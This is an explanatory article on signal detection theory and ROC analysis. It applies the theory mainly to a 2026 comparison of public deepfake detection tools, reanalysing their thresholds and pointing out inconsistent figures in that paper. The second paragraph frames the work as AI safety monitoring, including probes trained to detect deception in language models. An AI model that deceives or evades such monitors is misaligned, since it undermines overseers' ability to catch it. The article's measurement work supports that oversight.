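# Recall, Specificity and Thresholds in AI Detectors: What Signal Detection Theory Predicts for Safety Monitoring

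## Two kinds of error and the curve that connects them

Signal detection theory uses statistics to describe yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence. Engineers studying radar receivers and psychologists studying human sight and hearing developed it in the early 1950s. It is now a standard way to describe how well medical tests and machine-learning classifiers perform. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) mentions uses as varied as detecting tumours, explosives in luggage, cracks in aeroplane wings and lies.

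AI safety depends on several kinds of detector. Some judge whether an image is real or fake. Safety classifiers screen the requests that reach an AI system, or its outputs, for harmful content. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, for instance to pick up signs of deception. Any of these can miss what it should catch or flag what it should pass, and moving its threshold reduces one error but increases the other. In a 2026 comparison of deepfake tools, forensic tools and AI classifiers erred in opposite directions. This may reflect different thresholds rather than a difference in how well they tell real images from fake ones, and signal detection theory provides a way to calculate whether it does.

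### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 images, 100 of them fake, giving higher scores to images that look more like fakes. It flags every image that scores above a fixed threshold. Comparing its verdicts with the truth gives four counts. The numbers are invented, but they fit a detector of middling quality.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
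| Fake | 59 hits | 41 misses | 100 |
| Real | 90 false alarms | 810 correct passes | 900 |

Recall, also called the hit rate or true positive rate, is the share of fakes that the detector flags, here 59 of 100, or 59%. The false-alarm rate is the share of real images that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Specificity is the share of real images that it passes, here 90%. Since the detector either flags or passes each real image, specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate, and quoting both adds no information. The same terms apply to other detectors. A positive case is whatever the detector is supposed to catch (a fake, an unsafe output, a deceptive act), and every other case is negative.

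Each of those rates is calculated within one row of the table, but precision is calculated down a column. Of the 149 images that the detector flags, 59 are fake, so its precision is 40%. Because that column combines fake and real images, precision depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive, which is 10% here. If the same detector screens 10,000 images with only 100 fakes among them, it still catches 59 fakes but flags 990 real images, and its precision falls below 6%.

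Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a detector. This detector is 87% accurate, but one that labeled every image real would be 90% accurate and never catch a fake.

Testing on only one row can mislead just as easily. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, an article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a memory test in which a participant sees 25 studied faces again and says "yes" to all of them. The participant may have an excellent memory, or may remember nothing and say "yes" to every face. The test can distinguish between these possibilities only if it also includes new faces. Similarly, a test made up entirely of fakes can show only that a detector flags a lot.

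"Sensitivity" means recall in medicine, but in psychology it usually means how well an observer can tell the two kinds of case apart, whatever the observer's threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but doesn't change how well the observer can tell the cases apart. "Recall" for the first meaning and "discriminability" for the second are therefore clearer terms.

### Two bell curves and a threshold

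Detectors make errors because the scores of positive and innocent cases overlap. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with pressure in the eye, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their made-up figures, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 units of pressure and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 can only come from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 could come from either kind, so no threshold can separate the two groups without error.

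The simplest version of the theory assumes that the scores of innocent cases form a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the scores of positive cases form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. Scores are measured in standard deviations from the innocent average, which is therefore zero. The distance from there to the positive average is called the discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "dee prime". A threshold is a vertical line at some point t. The area under the innocent curve to the right of t is the false-alarm rate, and the area under the positive curve to the right of t is recall.

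A table of hits and misses doesn't show d′ directly, but we can calculate it from two rates using the function z. The value z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the average, that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(50%) is 0, because half the curve lies below the average, while z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The inverse function, Φ, turns a position back into a share.

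Now the derivation takes four lines.

1. The share of the innocent curve above t equals the share of a standard bell curve below −t. So z(false-alarm rate) = −t.
2. The positive curve is the same curve moved right by d′. So z(recall) = d′ − t.
3. Subtracting the first from the second removes t: **d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)**.
4. The midpoint between the two averages is d′/2, so the threshold's distance from it is t − d′/2. Adding the two z-values and multiplying by −½ gives exactly that distance: **c = −½[z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]**.

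The criterion, c, is 0 when the threshold is at the midpoint, where the detector misses positives at the same rate as it flags negatives. The detector flags more readily when c is negative and less readily when c is positive.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example in which the two curves are 2 standard deviations apart and the threshold is at 0.5. Recall is then 93.32% and the false-alarm rate is 30.85%, with z-values of 1.5 and −0.5. The difference between the z-values is 2, which matches the distance between the curves. Their sum is 1, and c is minus half of that, or −0.5. The threshold therefore lies half a standard deviation to the left of the midpoint, so the detector flags somewhat readily.

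The sign of c varies between sources. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values. The article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science omits it in the formula and data tables but follows the usual convention in its main worked example.

Wixted's worked example shows why it helps to measure d′ and c separately. Two people are tested on 25 old and 25 new faces. Participant A recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old, while Participant B recognises 98% and mistakes 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so on this model their memories are equally good, even though A gets 84% of the answers right and B gets 74%. They differ in c, which is 0 for A and about −1 for B, meaning that B says "yes" on weaker evidence.

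The formulas fail when a detector catches every fake or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. This happens often in small tests. A perfect record on 25 fakes hardly proves that the true recall is 100%, so the usual correction is to count half a miss, which gives 24.5 of 25, or 98%. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe an alternative that adds half a case to the hits, half a case to the false alarms, and one to each row total, whether or not any rate is extreme. With either correction, d′ partly reflects the size of the test.

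### Tracing one curve

A detector's recall and false-alarm rate at one threshold make up its operating point. Moving the threshold produces another operating point, and plotting them all, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and recall up the side, gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Under the equal-width model a single number, d′, fixes the whole curve. For any false-alarm rate,

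recall = Φ(d′ + z(false-alarm rate)).

If d′ is 1.5 and the false-alarm rate is 10%, z is −1.28. Adding 1.5 gives 0.22, and Φ(0.22) gives a hit rate of about 59%. This is the detector from the table of 1,000 images. The next table shows its hit rates at other thresholds, and the last column shows the hit rates of a better detector, with d′ = 2, at the same false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Threshold t | Criterion c (d′ = 1.5) | Recall (d′ = 1.5) | Recall (d′ = 2) |
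|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.58 | 20% | 37% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.53 | 59% | 76% |
| 30% | 0.52 | −0.23 | 84% | 93% |
| 60% | −0.25 | −1.00 | 96% | 99% |

The first and last rows for the d′ = 1.5 detector describe the same detector at different thresholds, though someone who saw only those two rows might well think they described different products. In the first row, the detector almost never flags a real image but misses four fakes in five, while in the last it catches nearly every fake but also flags most real images.

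As the false alarm rate rises, each further increase adds less recall. Going from 1% to 10% false alarms raises recall by 38 points, but going from 30% to 60% raises it by only about 12. The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of error is.

Swets and colleagues describe the same trade-off in breast-cancer screening, using illustrative numbers. If a radiologist calls for further tests whenever the estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5%, recall is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises them to 95% and 50%. This correctly flags 15 more of every 100 women with cancer but falsely flags 30 more of every 100 without it. The formula gives a d′ of 1.68 for the 5% threshold and 1.64 for the 2% threshold, so the two policies lie on one curve to within rounding.

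Flagging extra images at random also raises recall, but by less than lowering the threshold does for the same false-alarm rate. Starting from the 10% row, randomly flagging enough of the passed images to bring the false-alarm rate up to 30% raises recall to only about 68%. Lowering the threshold to reach the same 30% raises recall to 84%, because it flags the highest-scoring of the remaining images first.

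Tracing the curve is easy for software that keeps its scores, because one can move the threshold from top to bottom and record the two rates at each step. It is harder for a person, whose threshold can't be set directly. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, discuss tasters who must pick out slightly rancid food. Their imaginary taster spots 68% of the rancid samples and wrongly rejects 30% of the good ones. An experimenter can make the taster more or less willing to say "rancid" by changing how often rancid samples turn up, and each change gives a new point on the same curve. Making the bad samples more rancid puts the taster on a higher curve. The taster now spots perhaps 80% of them at the same 30% false-alarm rate, which raises d′ from about 1.0 to about 1.4.

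An easier method is to ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that each boundary between two ratings then works as a threshold, so a six-point scale yields five points on the curve. The method suits forensic tools, which display traces such as compression or noise patterns that a person uses to judge whether someone altered the image. Without ratings, that person's judgments give only one operating point, and the rest of the curve has to be guessed.

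### The area under the curve

A common summary of the whole curve is the area under it, the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. A score no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1.

In the equal-width model the AUC follows from d′. Subtract the innocent case's score from the positive case's score. On average the difference is d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because each score has a variance of 1 and the variances of independent scores add. The positive case wins whenever the difference is above zero, and the chance of that is

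**AUC = Φ(d′/√2).**

For d′ = 1.5, the area under the curve is 0.856. Wichchukit and O'Mahony report the matching figures for tasters who must choose the stronger of two samples presented side by side: 76% correct at a d′ of 1, 86% at 1.5, 92% at 2 and 98% at 3. This choice involves no threshold, so the score measures discriminability alone.

This detector has an AUC of 0.856, but it catches only a fifth of the fakes when it is limited to flagging 1% of real images. The AUC averages recall over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, including rates that no operator would tolerate, so it can overstate how well a detector performs when false alarms must be rare.

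### What the theory predicts

Signal detection theory's central prediction is that if a detector's score distributions stay fixed, changing its threshold moves recall and the false-alarm rate in the same direction along a single curve. To increase recall without raising the false-alarm rate, the detector needs a score that better separates positives from negatives.

Lowering a detector's threshold cannot reduce its recall or its false alarm rate, because every case that was above the old threshold is also above the new one. By the same reasoning, raising the threshold cannot increase either rate. This is true of any score, whether or not its distributions are bell curves, so changing the threshold alone cannot produce more recall with fewer false alarms. If a new version of a detector achieves both on the same cases, something other than the threshold has changed.

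The ROC curve depends only on the order in which the score ranks the cases. Squaring a positive score or converting it into a calibrated probability doesn't change the order, so it doesn't change the curve. A better score has to rank more positives above more negatives, usually because it draws on more evidence or weighs the evidence better. Swets and colleagues describe statistical prediction rules for this purpose, which use past cases with known outcomes to determine which clues matter and how much. They treat these rules as one way to improve diagnosis and the choice of threshold as another, and they observe that few people had tried to evaluate methods for choosing a threshold.

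Confusing discriminability with the threshold leads to wasted effort. For example, factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because the inspectors become less willing to call an item faulty, rather than because fatigue makes them worse at telling faulty items from good ones. They add that the remedies for the first problem would not fix the second.

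The same authors discuss a case even closer to the dispute over deepfake tools. Two tests for the same mental disorder sometimes disagree, with one showing both a higher hit rate and a higher false-alarm rate. They say this typically happens because the tests use different criteria. That is a reasonable first suspicion whenever two detectors show opposite weaknesses. A lower threshold raises both rates, but a detector whose score separates the two classes less well can show the same pattern if its threshold is much lower. Deciding between these explanations requires the actual rates, because the direction of the difference is the same in both cases.

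A detector stays on the same curve only while its score distributions stay fixed. Suppose a new image generator produces fakes that resemble photographs more closely than the old ones did. The distribution of scores for fakes shifts lower, so recall drops even though the threshold and the false-alarm rate haven't changed. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the recall but raise the false-alarm rate, and recall at a given false-alarm rate would still be lower than before.

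### When the two curves differ in width

The equal-width assumption is convenient but often wrong. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, examined ROC curves from psychology experiments and several practical fields of diagnosis. The ROCs were close to straight lines when plotted as z(recall) against z(false-alarm rate), which supports treating the innocent and positive curves as bell-shaped. But the slopes of these lines varied. The slope equals the width of the innocent curve divided by the width of the positive curve, so equal widths would have given a slope of 1 every time.

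Unequal widths don't change the main prediction that the two rates rise and fall together along one curve, but they do make d′ depend on the threshold. Suppose innocent scores have a standard deviation of 1, positive scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and their averages are 1.5 apart. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this detector has a recall of 29%, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.78. At a false-alarm rate of 60%, it has a recall of 88%, and the formula gives 0.92. An analyst with those two operating points would conclude that one detector was about twice as good as the other, even though both points come from the same detector at different thresholds.

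The remedy is to measure several operating points, fit the line and compare areas. The slope cannot be estimated from a single pair of rates, and Stanislaw and Todorov state that the assumption cannot be tested with yes-or-no data. Any d′ calculated from a single published recall and false-alarm rate therefore depends on that assumption.

### Where the theory came from

Wixted traces the idea of noisy judgement to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the felt heaviness of a weight varies at random from one lifting to the next. The modern theory grew out of radar, where an operator had to tell the echo of an aircraft from electrical noise. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) posed the general problem of how an observer should decide whether a voltage that varies over time is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Work on radar showed that the receiver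 should calculate a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the observation is with a signal than without one, and compare it with a threshold. The "receiver" in the curve's name comes from this work. Accounts differ on when the curve first appeared. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* places the first ROC plots in radar work before and during the Second World War, while Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), suggests that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox may have been the first to propose them.

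Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, and according to Acoustics Today (2021) their colleague Spike Tanner applied their mathematics to human perception. David Green and John Swets extended that work, and their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* became the standard reference. In medicine, the radiologist Garland had told the Radiological Society of North America in 1949 that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov say this was disturbing and mysterious until researchers found that different thresholds partly explained the disagreement. Lusted introduced ROC analysis to radiology in 1971, as *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists' performance by visual search task* recounts. Pattern recognition researchers adopted detection theory early, and machine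 learning took it from them. The elementary theory has barely changed since the 1950s, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes it as essentially a solved problem.

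## What the deepfake-tool comparison measured

In a University College Dublin study, *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (2026), Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues compared six free tools because researchers publish many detection algorithms but seldom evaluate the tools investigators use. Three were forensic tools (Forensically, FotoForensics and the browser plug-in InVID & WeVerify), and three were AI image classifiers (FaceOnLive, Bitmind and DecopyAI). Two professional investigators with law-enforcement experience did the testing.

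The comparison tested the two groups of tools on separate sets of images. The forensic tools were given 100 images, 63 fake and 37 real. Some of the fakes were entirely AI-generated, and others were photographs in which someone had copied, replaced or removed an object. Of the real images, 19 had harmless edits such as cropping or resizing, because almost every photograph in circulation has had similar edits.

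The classifiers got a different 150 images, 90 fake and 60 real, most of them faces. The fakes came from several types of generator, including the face-swapping program SimSwap and HeyGen, a commercial service that makes avatars and lip-synced faces. Before anyone ran the classifiers, one investigator judged the same 150 images by eye, using only a zoom function and spending an average of 43 seconds on each.

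### From image to verdict

A forensic tool doesn't return a verdict. FotoForensics is, by its own description, like a microscope and offers no automated result. Its main method, error level analysis, maps how strongly JPEG compression has affected each part of a picture. Similar surfaces should look similar on the map, and so should similar edges. A face pasted in from another photograph may stand out because it has a different compression history.

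A region may also stand out for innocent reasons. FotoForensics' *Tutorial* gives the example of a white edge around a person's hair that stops at the body. Someone may have spliced the head on, but selective sharpening or strong contrast between the hair and the background can leave the same edge. The map shows the inconsistency but not its cause, so the analyst has to decide whether it is suspicious enough.

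An analyst sets the threshold by deciding how much evidence is enough to call an image fake. One who does so as soon as one map looks odd has a lower threshold than one who waits for several maps to agree, even if both read the same maps equally well. Forensically has sliders for settings such as block size and minimum similarity, but these only change the evidence on the screen, and the user still makes the final judgement. Rettinger and colleagues found that different slider settings often gave contradictory results for the same image. The other two forensic tools have no sensitivity controls.

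InVID & WeVerify is a bundle of tools, and Rettinger and colleagues evaluated it as a forensic tool. Their figures therefore describe a person's interpretation of its forensic filters and don't apply to its AI detectors. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 140,000 users and lists forensic analysis and synthetic-image detection as separate functions. *InVID*, a guide from the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, describes AI detectors that only registered users can open, including one that scores videos and colours the result red above 0.60.

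The three AI classifiers give each uploaded image a real-or-fake label and a percentage. The developer sets the threshold for the label and users can't change it, but they can apply their own cut-off to the percentage. To do that, they need to know what the percentage means, which varies by tool. DecopyAI and FaceOnLive report the estimated probability that the image is fake. Bitmind reports confidence in its own label, so "95%" beside a "real" label corresponds to an estimated 5% chance that the image is fake. Rettinger and colleagues converted Bitmind's scores to match the others.

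### Recall, specificity and the implied thresholds

Rettinger and colleagues published recall and specificity for each tool, but not d′ or c. The last two columns below show these values, calculated from the published rates with the equal-width formulas. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets are also not in the paper. They were calculated from the image counts that the percentages imply, using Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples.

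| | Recall | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | 83% (71–90) | 70% (54–83) | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| FotoForensics | 84% (73–91) | 57% (41–71) | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| InVID & WeVerify | 87% (77–93) | 38% (24–54) | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| FaceOnLive | 70% (60–78) | 92% (82–96) | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Bitmind | 52% (42–62) | 92% (82–96) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| DecopyAI | 48% (38–58) | 93% (84–97) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Investigator by eye | 94% (88–98) | 93% (84–97) | 3.0 | 0.0 |

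DecopyAI's recall and false-alarm rate have z-values of −0.05 and −1.48, which give a d′ of 1.43 and a criterion of 0.76.

All three forensic tools have a negative criterion, meaning that the people using them were quick to call an image fake, while all three classifiers have a positive one. Yet Forensically, Bitmind and DecopyAI have nearly the same d′. Under the signal detection model, they separate fakes from real images about equally well, and their published rates differ mainly because their thresholds differ.

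If DecopyAI's developer lowered its threshold until it flagged 30% of real images, the same share as Forensically's user, it would catch about 82% of fakes, against 83% for Forensically. The z-value of 30% is −0.52, adding DecopyAI's d′ of 1.43 gives 0.90, and Φ(0.90) is 0.82. Similarly, an analyst who used Forensically strictly enough to flag only 7% of real images would catch about 50% of fakes, against DecopyAI's 48%. For this pair, the contrast in the published rates is almost exactly what the model predicts from a difference in thresholds alone.

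The six tools don't all distinguish real images from fakes equally well. FaceOnLive has a d′ of 1.9. The InVID & WeVerify plug-in has a d′ of only 0.8, the lowest of the six, although it had the highest recall. The plug-in's user caught 87% of fakes but also flagged 62% of real images. If FaceOnLive flagged as many real images, the model predicts that it would catch 99% of fakes.

Rettinger and colleagues are too harsh in describing the plug-in's 38% specificity as worse than chance. A person who flagged 62% of images at random would get the same specificity but would catch only 62% of the fakes. The plug-in's user did better, but not by much.

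Forensically and DecopyAI had nearly equal d′ values, but with so few images, the 95% interval for each runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.0, and the true values could differ by as much as 0.8 in either direction. The gap between their criteria is more certain, at about 1.0 with an interval from 0.6 to 1.4. The data therefore support a difference in thresholds more strongly than they support equal d′. The data also include only one operating point per tool, which is not enough by itself to establish the cause of a difference.

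### Fakes that a lower threshold might not reach

The classifiers' results also varied widely with the program that made the fake. The table shows how many fakes each classifier caught. A GAN (generative adversarial network) is an older type of image generator, and diffusion models are the newer type behind products such as Midjourney.

| Source of the fakes | Images | DecopyAI | FaceOnLive | Bitmind |
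|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| StarGAN2 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Other GANs | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| SimSwap | 10 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Diffusion models, faces | 20 | 9 | 17 | 14 |
| Diffusion models, scenes | 20 | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| HeyGen | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A difference in thresholds can't explain the variation within a column. DecopyAI used one threshold throughout, and its false-alarm rate on the 60 real images is the same for every comparison. It caught all ten StyleGAN3 images but only one StarGAN2 image, so its scores for those two groups must have differed. With the half-case correction for perfect and zero scores, DecopyAI's d′ is about 3.1 for StyleGAN3, 0.2 for StarGAN2 and −0.2 for HeyGen. Its overall d′ of 1.4 is an average over the mixture of fakes in the test. Without the ten HeyGen images, it would be 1.6, and FaceOnLive's would rise from 1.9 to 2.2.

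The three classifiers each labeled all ten HeyGen images as real. That is a small sample, and a classifier that caught a quarter of HeyGen's output would still miss ten in a row about 6% of the time. Three classifiers are less likely to all miss ten by chance, though they judged the same images and may share weaknesses. The investigator caught at least nine of the ten, so the images were not hard for a person to detect.

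Low resolution may help explain why FaceOnLive missed all ten HeyGen images, though the breakdown by generator doesn't show this. FaceOnLive caught 35 of the 36 fakes whose longest side exceeded 500 pixels, but only 28 of the 54 smaller ones. Since it missed just one larger fake, at least nine of the HeyGen images must have been small. Size can't fully explain the misses, because FaceOnLive caught more than half of the small fakes from other generators. But it might have done better on larger HeyGen images.

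The scores matter even more than the counts in judging whether a lower threshold would recover these misses. Rettinger and colleagues averaged the estimated probability of a fake within each of the four outcomes.

| Average score | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Real images flagged | Real images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecopyAI | 88% | 4% | 94% | 3% |
| FaceOnLive | 95% | 7% | 76% | 4% |
| Bitmind | 86% | 24% | 80% | 24% |

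A missed fake scores below the threshold by definition, which partly explains the low averages in the second column. But these averages are far below the threshold and close to the averages for real images. A user who saw DecopyAI give an image 4% would have no reason to doubt the "real" label. HeyGen images averaged 0.05%, and the nine StarGAN2 images that DecopyAI missed averaged 0.28%, both lower than the 3% average for real images that it passed.

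Those figures cast doubt on the 82% recall that the model predicts for DecopyAI. Lowering its threshold to a score of 20% would add only about six flagged images, fake and real together, because nearly all the images it passes score below that. To flag 30% of real images, it would need a threshold among the many scores near zero. At that threshold, it would have to catch 74 of the 90 fakes to match the prediction, including at least three from the HeyGen and StarGAN2 images that it currently misses. Averages don't show the exact order of the scores, and a few high-scoring real images could have raised the 3% figure. Even so, a single bell curve poorly describes fakes that gather at both ends of the scale, and the true recall may well be lower.

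Rettinger and colleagues conclude that the confidence scores don't indicate when a classifier is wrong, and their averages for missed fakes support this. They make a stronger claim about false alarms, reporting that DecopyAI was more confident when it wrongly flagged a real image than when it caught a fake, and that the other two classifiers showed a weaker form of the same pattern. But DecopyAI's 94% average for false alarms comes from only four images, and the averages for the other two show the opposite pattern. FaceOnLive averaged 76% on false alarms and 95% on the fakes it caught, and Bitmind averaged 80% and 86%.

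### The images and the judges

Rettinger and colleagues deliberately used different sets of images for the two kinds of tool, so that they could test the forensic tools on tampered photographs and the classifiers on images from many kinds of generator. But d′ depends on the images as well as the tool. If the forensic set was harder, Forensically may be better than DecopyAI despite their similar scores, and if it was easier, DecopyAI may be better.

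Harmless edits probably made the forensic set harder. Cropping, resizing and resaving a file all leave traces, and a forensic tool displays them whether or not anyone meant to deceive. According to FotoForensics, an insurer counts a picture as "real" only if it comes straight from the camera, while a newspaper accepts minor touch-ups. An analyst who reports signs of alteration in a resized photograph is right by the insurer's standard, but the study scores this as a false alarm.

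All 11 of Forensically's false alarms and all 16 of FotoForensics's could have been on the 19 edited photographs. InVID & WeVerify had 23 false alarms, so at least four were on unedited pictures. In one false alarm that Rettinger and colleagues illustrate, strongly coloured objects against a contrasting background set off several of the plug-in's filters at once.

The classifiers may have had an advantage on real images. Many came from public collections of faces, such as CelebA and FFHQ, and the classifiers' developers don't disclose their training data. If a classifier had trained on the same photographs, it would be unusually good at labeling them real, and its specificity on new photographs would be lower than 92% or 93%.

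The investigator's d′ of 3.0 is far above every tool's, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, about 2.4, is close to the upper end of FaceOnLive's. In 80% to 89% of the disagreements with each classifier, the investigator called the image fake and the classifier called it real. But these results come from one person and one set of images. All 20 real scenes were frames from surveillance footage, so their look may have revealed that they were real, and the investigator classified all 40 scenes correctly. The confidence intervals account only for which images happened to be in the sample, not for differences between people, who vary in both skill and threshold.

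The same problem affects the forensic tools more seriously, since a person's judgement is part of every result. Investigators using these tools classified 69% to 78% of the forensic set correctly, while the investigator working by eye got 94% of the classifier set right. Nobody judged the forensic set by eye, so the lower scores could come from the forensic displays, harder images, or both. A suspicion rating with each forensic verdict would have helped. The investigator did give ratings, from 1 to 5, when judging by eye, but the published breakdown doesn't separate real images from fakes.

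### Numbers in the paper that conflict

Rettinger and colleagues give InVID & WeVerify's recall as 83% in their text but 87% in their main table. The 87% is probably correct, because the table's accuracy of 69% and precision of 71% both fit 55 fakes caught out of 63, which is 87%. With 83%, the forensic plug-in's d′ would fall from 0.8 to about 0.6.

The number of tampered photographs is less clear. One passage divides the 63 fakes into 53 AI-generated images and 10 tampered ones, but the paper's list of forgery types has 19 tampered images, which would make 72 fakes and 109 images in total rather than 100. Some images may belong to two types. Rettinger and colleagues report that each forensic tool detected 81.1% of the AI-generated images, which is 43 of 53. If there were only ten tampered photographs, detecting all of them would bring the plug-in's total to 53 of 63, or 84%, so its published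 recall of 87% would be impossible.

That 81.1% is the paper's evidence that tools designed to find tampering also work on fully generated images. All three tools gave the same result, possibly because they all use error level analysis. But the investigators could also see the pictures, and may have recognised the same fakes each time regardless of what the tools displayed.

The classifiers' figures are much more consistent. The hits in the breakdown by generator add up to 43 for DecopyAI, 63 for FaceOnLive and 47 for Bitmind, which exactly match the recall figures in the main table.

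A later version of the work makes more cautious claims. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) say in their abstract for DFRWS APAC 2026, a digital forensics conference, that the two kinds of tool showed distinct error patterns "within their respective datasets". The March version had called the difference a fundamental complementarity. It had also said that the investigator "substantially" outperformed the tools, whereas the abstract reports a higher "point estimate" of accuracy for the investigator than for the classifiers on the one set of images they shared. Forensic assessments are now said to mistake innocent traces for manipulation "sometimes" rather than "routinely". DFRWS's *APAC 2026* (2026), the conference programme, lists the paper for 22 October under a new title that calls it an evaluation of "forensic reliability". The paper recommends using the tools for early triage, with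 a documented human review, and never as standalone evidence.

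## Telling a shifted threshold from better discrimination

Forensically and DecopyAI have nearly the same d′ but different criteria, as one would expect if only their thresholds differed. But the Dublin comparison gave them different images and recorded one operating point for each, so their rates can't settle the matter. The claim that two detectors with opposite weaknesses differ only in threshold rests on three premises:

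1. Each detector orders cases by a graded score.
2. The two orderings are equally good on the same cases, so both detectors have the same ROC curve.
3. The people running the detectors can move the thresholds.

If all this is true, an operator can match either detector's recall and false-alarm rate to the other's by moving its threshold. Graded scores and a shared curve are enough to explain the contrast between the detectors, and adjustable thresholds are needed only to remove it.

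### What would show each premise to be false

Some detectors have no graded score. A program that looks an image up in a list of known fakes either finds it or doesn't, so it has only one operating point. Tied scores cause a milder version of this problem by reducing the number of operating points. Suppose a classifier gives a score of exactly zero to 700 of 900 real images and 30 of 100 fakes. A threshold just above zero yields 70% recall with a 22% false alarm rate, and the next lower threshold flags every image.

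Human judges give verdicts rather than scores, but they may still have graded evidence in mind. A researcher can check by asking them how suspicious each image seemed. If the images a judge called real but found slightly suspicious are fake no more often than those the judge found not at all suspicious, lowering the threshold would do no better than flagging some of the images judged real at random.

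If one detector catches more fakes than another at the same false-alarm rate on the same cases, the two don't rank those cases equally well. Detectors with equal AUCs can still differ in this way, because their ROC curves can cross. The equal-width detector with a d′ of 1.5 has an AUC of 0.856. So does a detector whose fake scores are one and a half times as spread out as its real scores, with averages 1.91 real-score standard deviations apart. At a 30% false-alarm rate, the first catches 84% of fakes and the second 82%, but at 1% the first catches 20% and the second 39%. Even detectors with identical curves may disagree about particular images after their thresholds are set to give the same rates.

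Users can't move a threshold when a product shows a label and no score. A human analyst whose manager asks for fewer false alarms may raise their threshold by demanding more evidence, but may also spend longer on each image. The extra time changes the evidence itself, so the new operating point lies on a different ROC curve.

### One operating point fits many curves

A detector that catches 59% of fakes with 10% false alarms fits the equal-width model with a d′ of 1.5. It also fits models in which the fakes' scores are more or less spread out than the real images' scores. Let the real scores have a standard deviation of 1, and let the fake scores have a standard deviation s and an average m. Then

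recall = Φ((m + z(false-alarm rate))/s).

For any s, setting m to 1.28 + 0.22s makes the curve pass through the observed point. The table compares three choices of s.

| False-alarm rate | Recall if s = 0.7 | Recall if s = 1 | Recall if s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 20% | 32% |
| 10% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 30% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| 60% | 99% | 96% | 89% |

All three models fit the test results perfectly, but an operator who had to keep false alarms to 1% would catch three times as many fakes under the last model as under the first.

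The uncertainty is wider still if we don't assume bell curves, only that the ROC curve never bends upward, meaning that each extra false alarm adds no more recall than the one before. Recall at 1% false alarms must then be at least a tenth of the 59% observed at 10% false alarms, or about 6%. It can be at most 55%, the value on a straight line from the top right corner of the graph through the observed point. At 30% false alarms, recall could be anything from 68% to 100%.

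### What two operating points can rule out

Two points can sometimes show that two detectors lie on different curves, even without any scores. If another detector catches 70% of the same fakes with 5% false alarms, it has lower rates of both errors than the 59% detector. Changing the threshold can't lower both rates, though with small samples the difference may be due to chance.

The detector with 59% recall separates fakes from real images better than a rival with 65% recall and 30% false alarms. If it also flagged a random share of the images it passed, it could reach 68% recall at the rival's false-alarm rate, so the two differ in more than their thresholds. In the Dublin figures, random flagging could account for nearly all of the difference between two tools. If FaceOnLive's user had also flagged a random 59% of the images it passed, recall would have been about 88% with 62% false alarms.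 Those are almost exactly the rates for InVID & WeVerify, though the two tools were tested on different images.

If the rival catches 84% with 30% false alarms, both detectors' points fit the d′ = 1.5 curve. They also fit many pairs of different curves, so telling a shifted threshold from better discrimination requires measuring each detector at more thresholds.

### Measuring more of the curve

For software, researchers can vary the threshold applied to both detectors' saved scores on the same labelled cases, then compare recall at equal false-alarm rates. If recall matches to within sampling error at every rate, a shifted threshold could still explain the detectors' different results. The number of innocent cases limits how finely researchers can set the false-alarm rate. With 60 real images, it moves in steps of 1.7 percentage points, so the test can't measure recall at a 1% false-alarm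 rate.

People's ratings can be used in the same way. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied the method to people's ratings of how reliable headlines were, on a scale from 1 to 7. They treated each step of the scale as a threshold, joined the resulting points with straight lines and measured the area under those lines. This slightly underestimates the area under a smooth curve.

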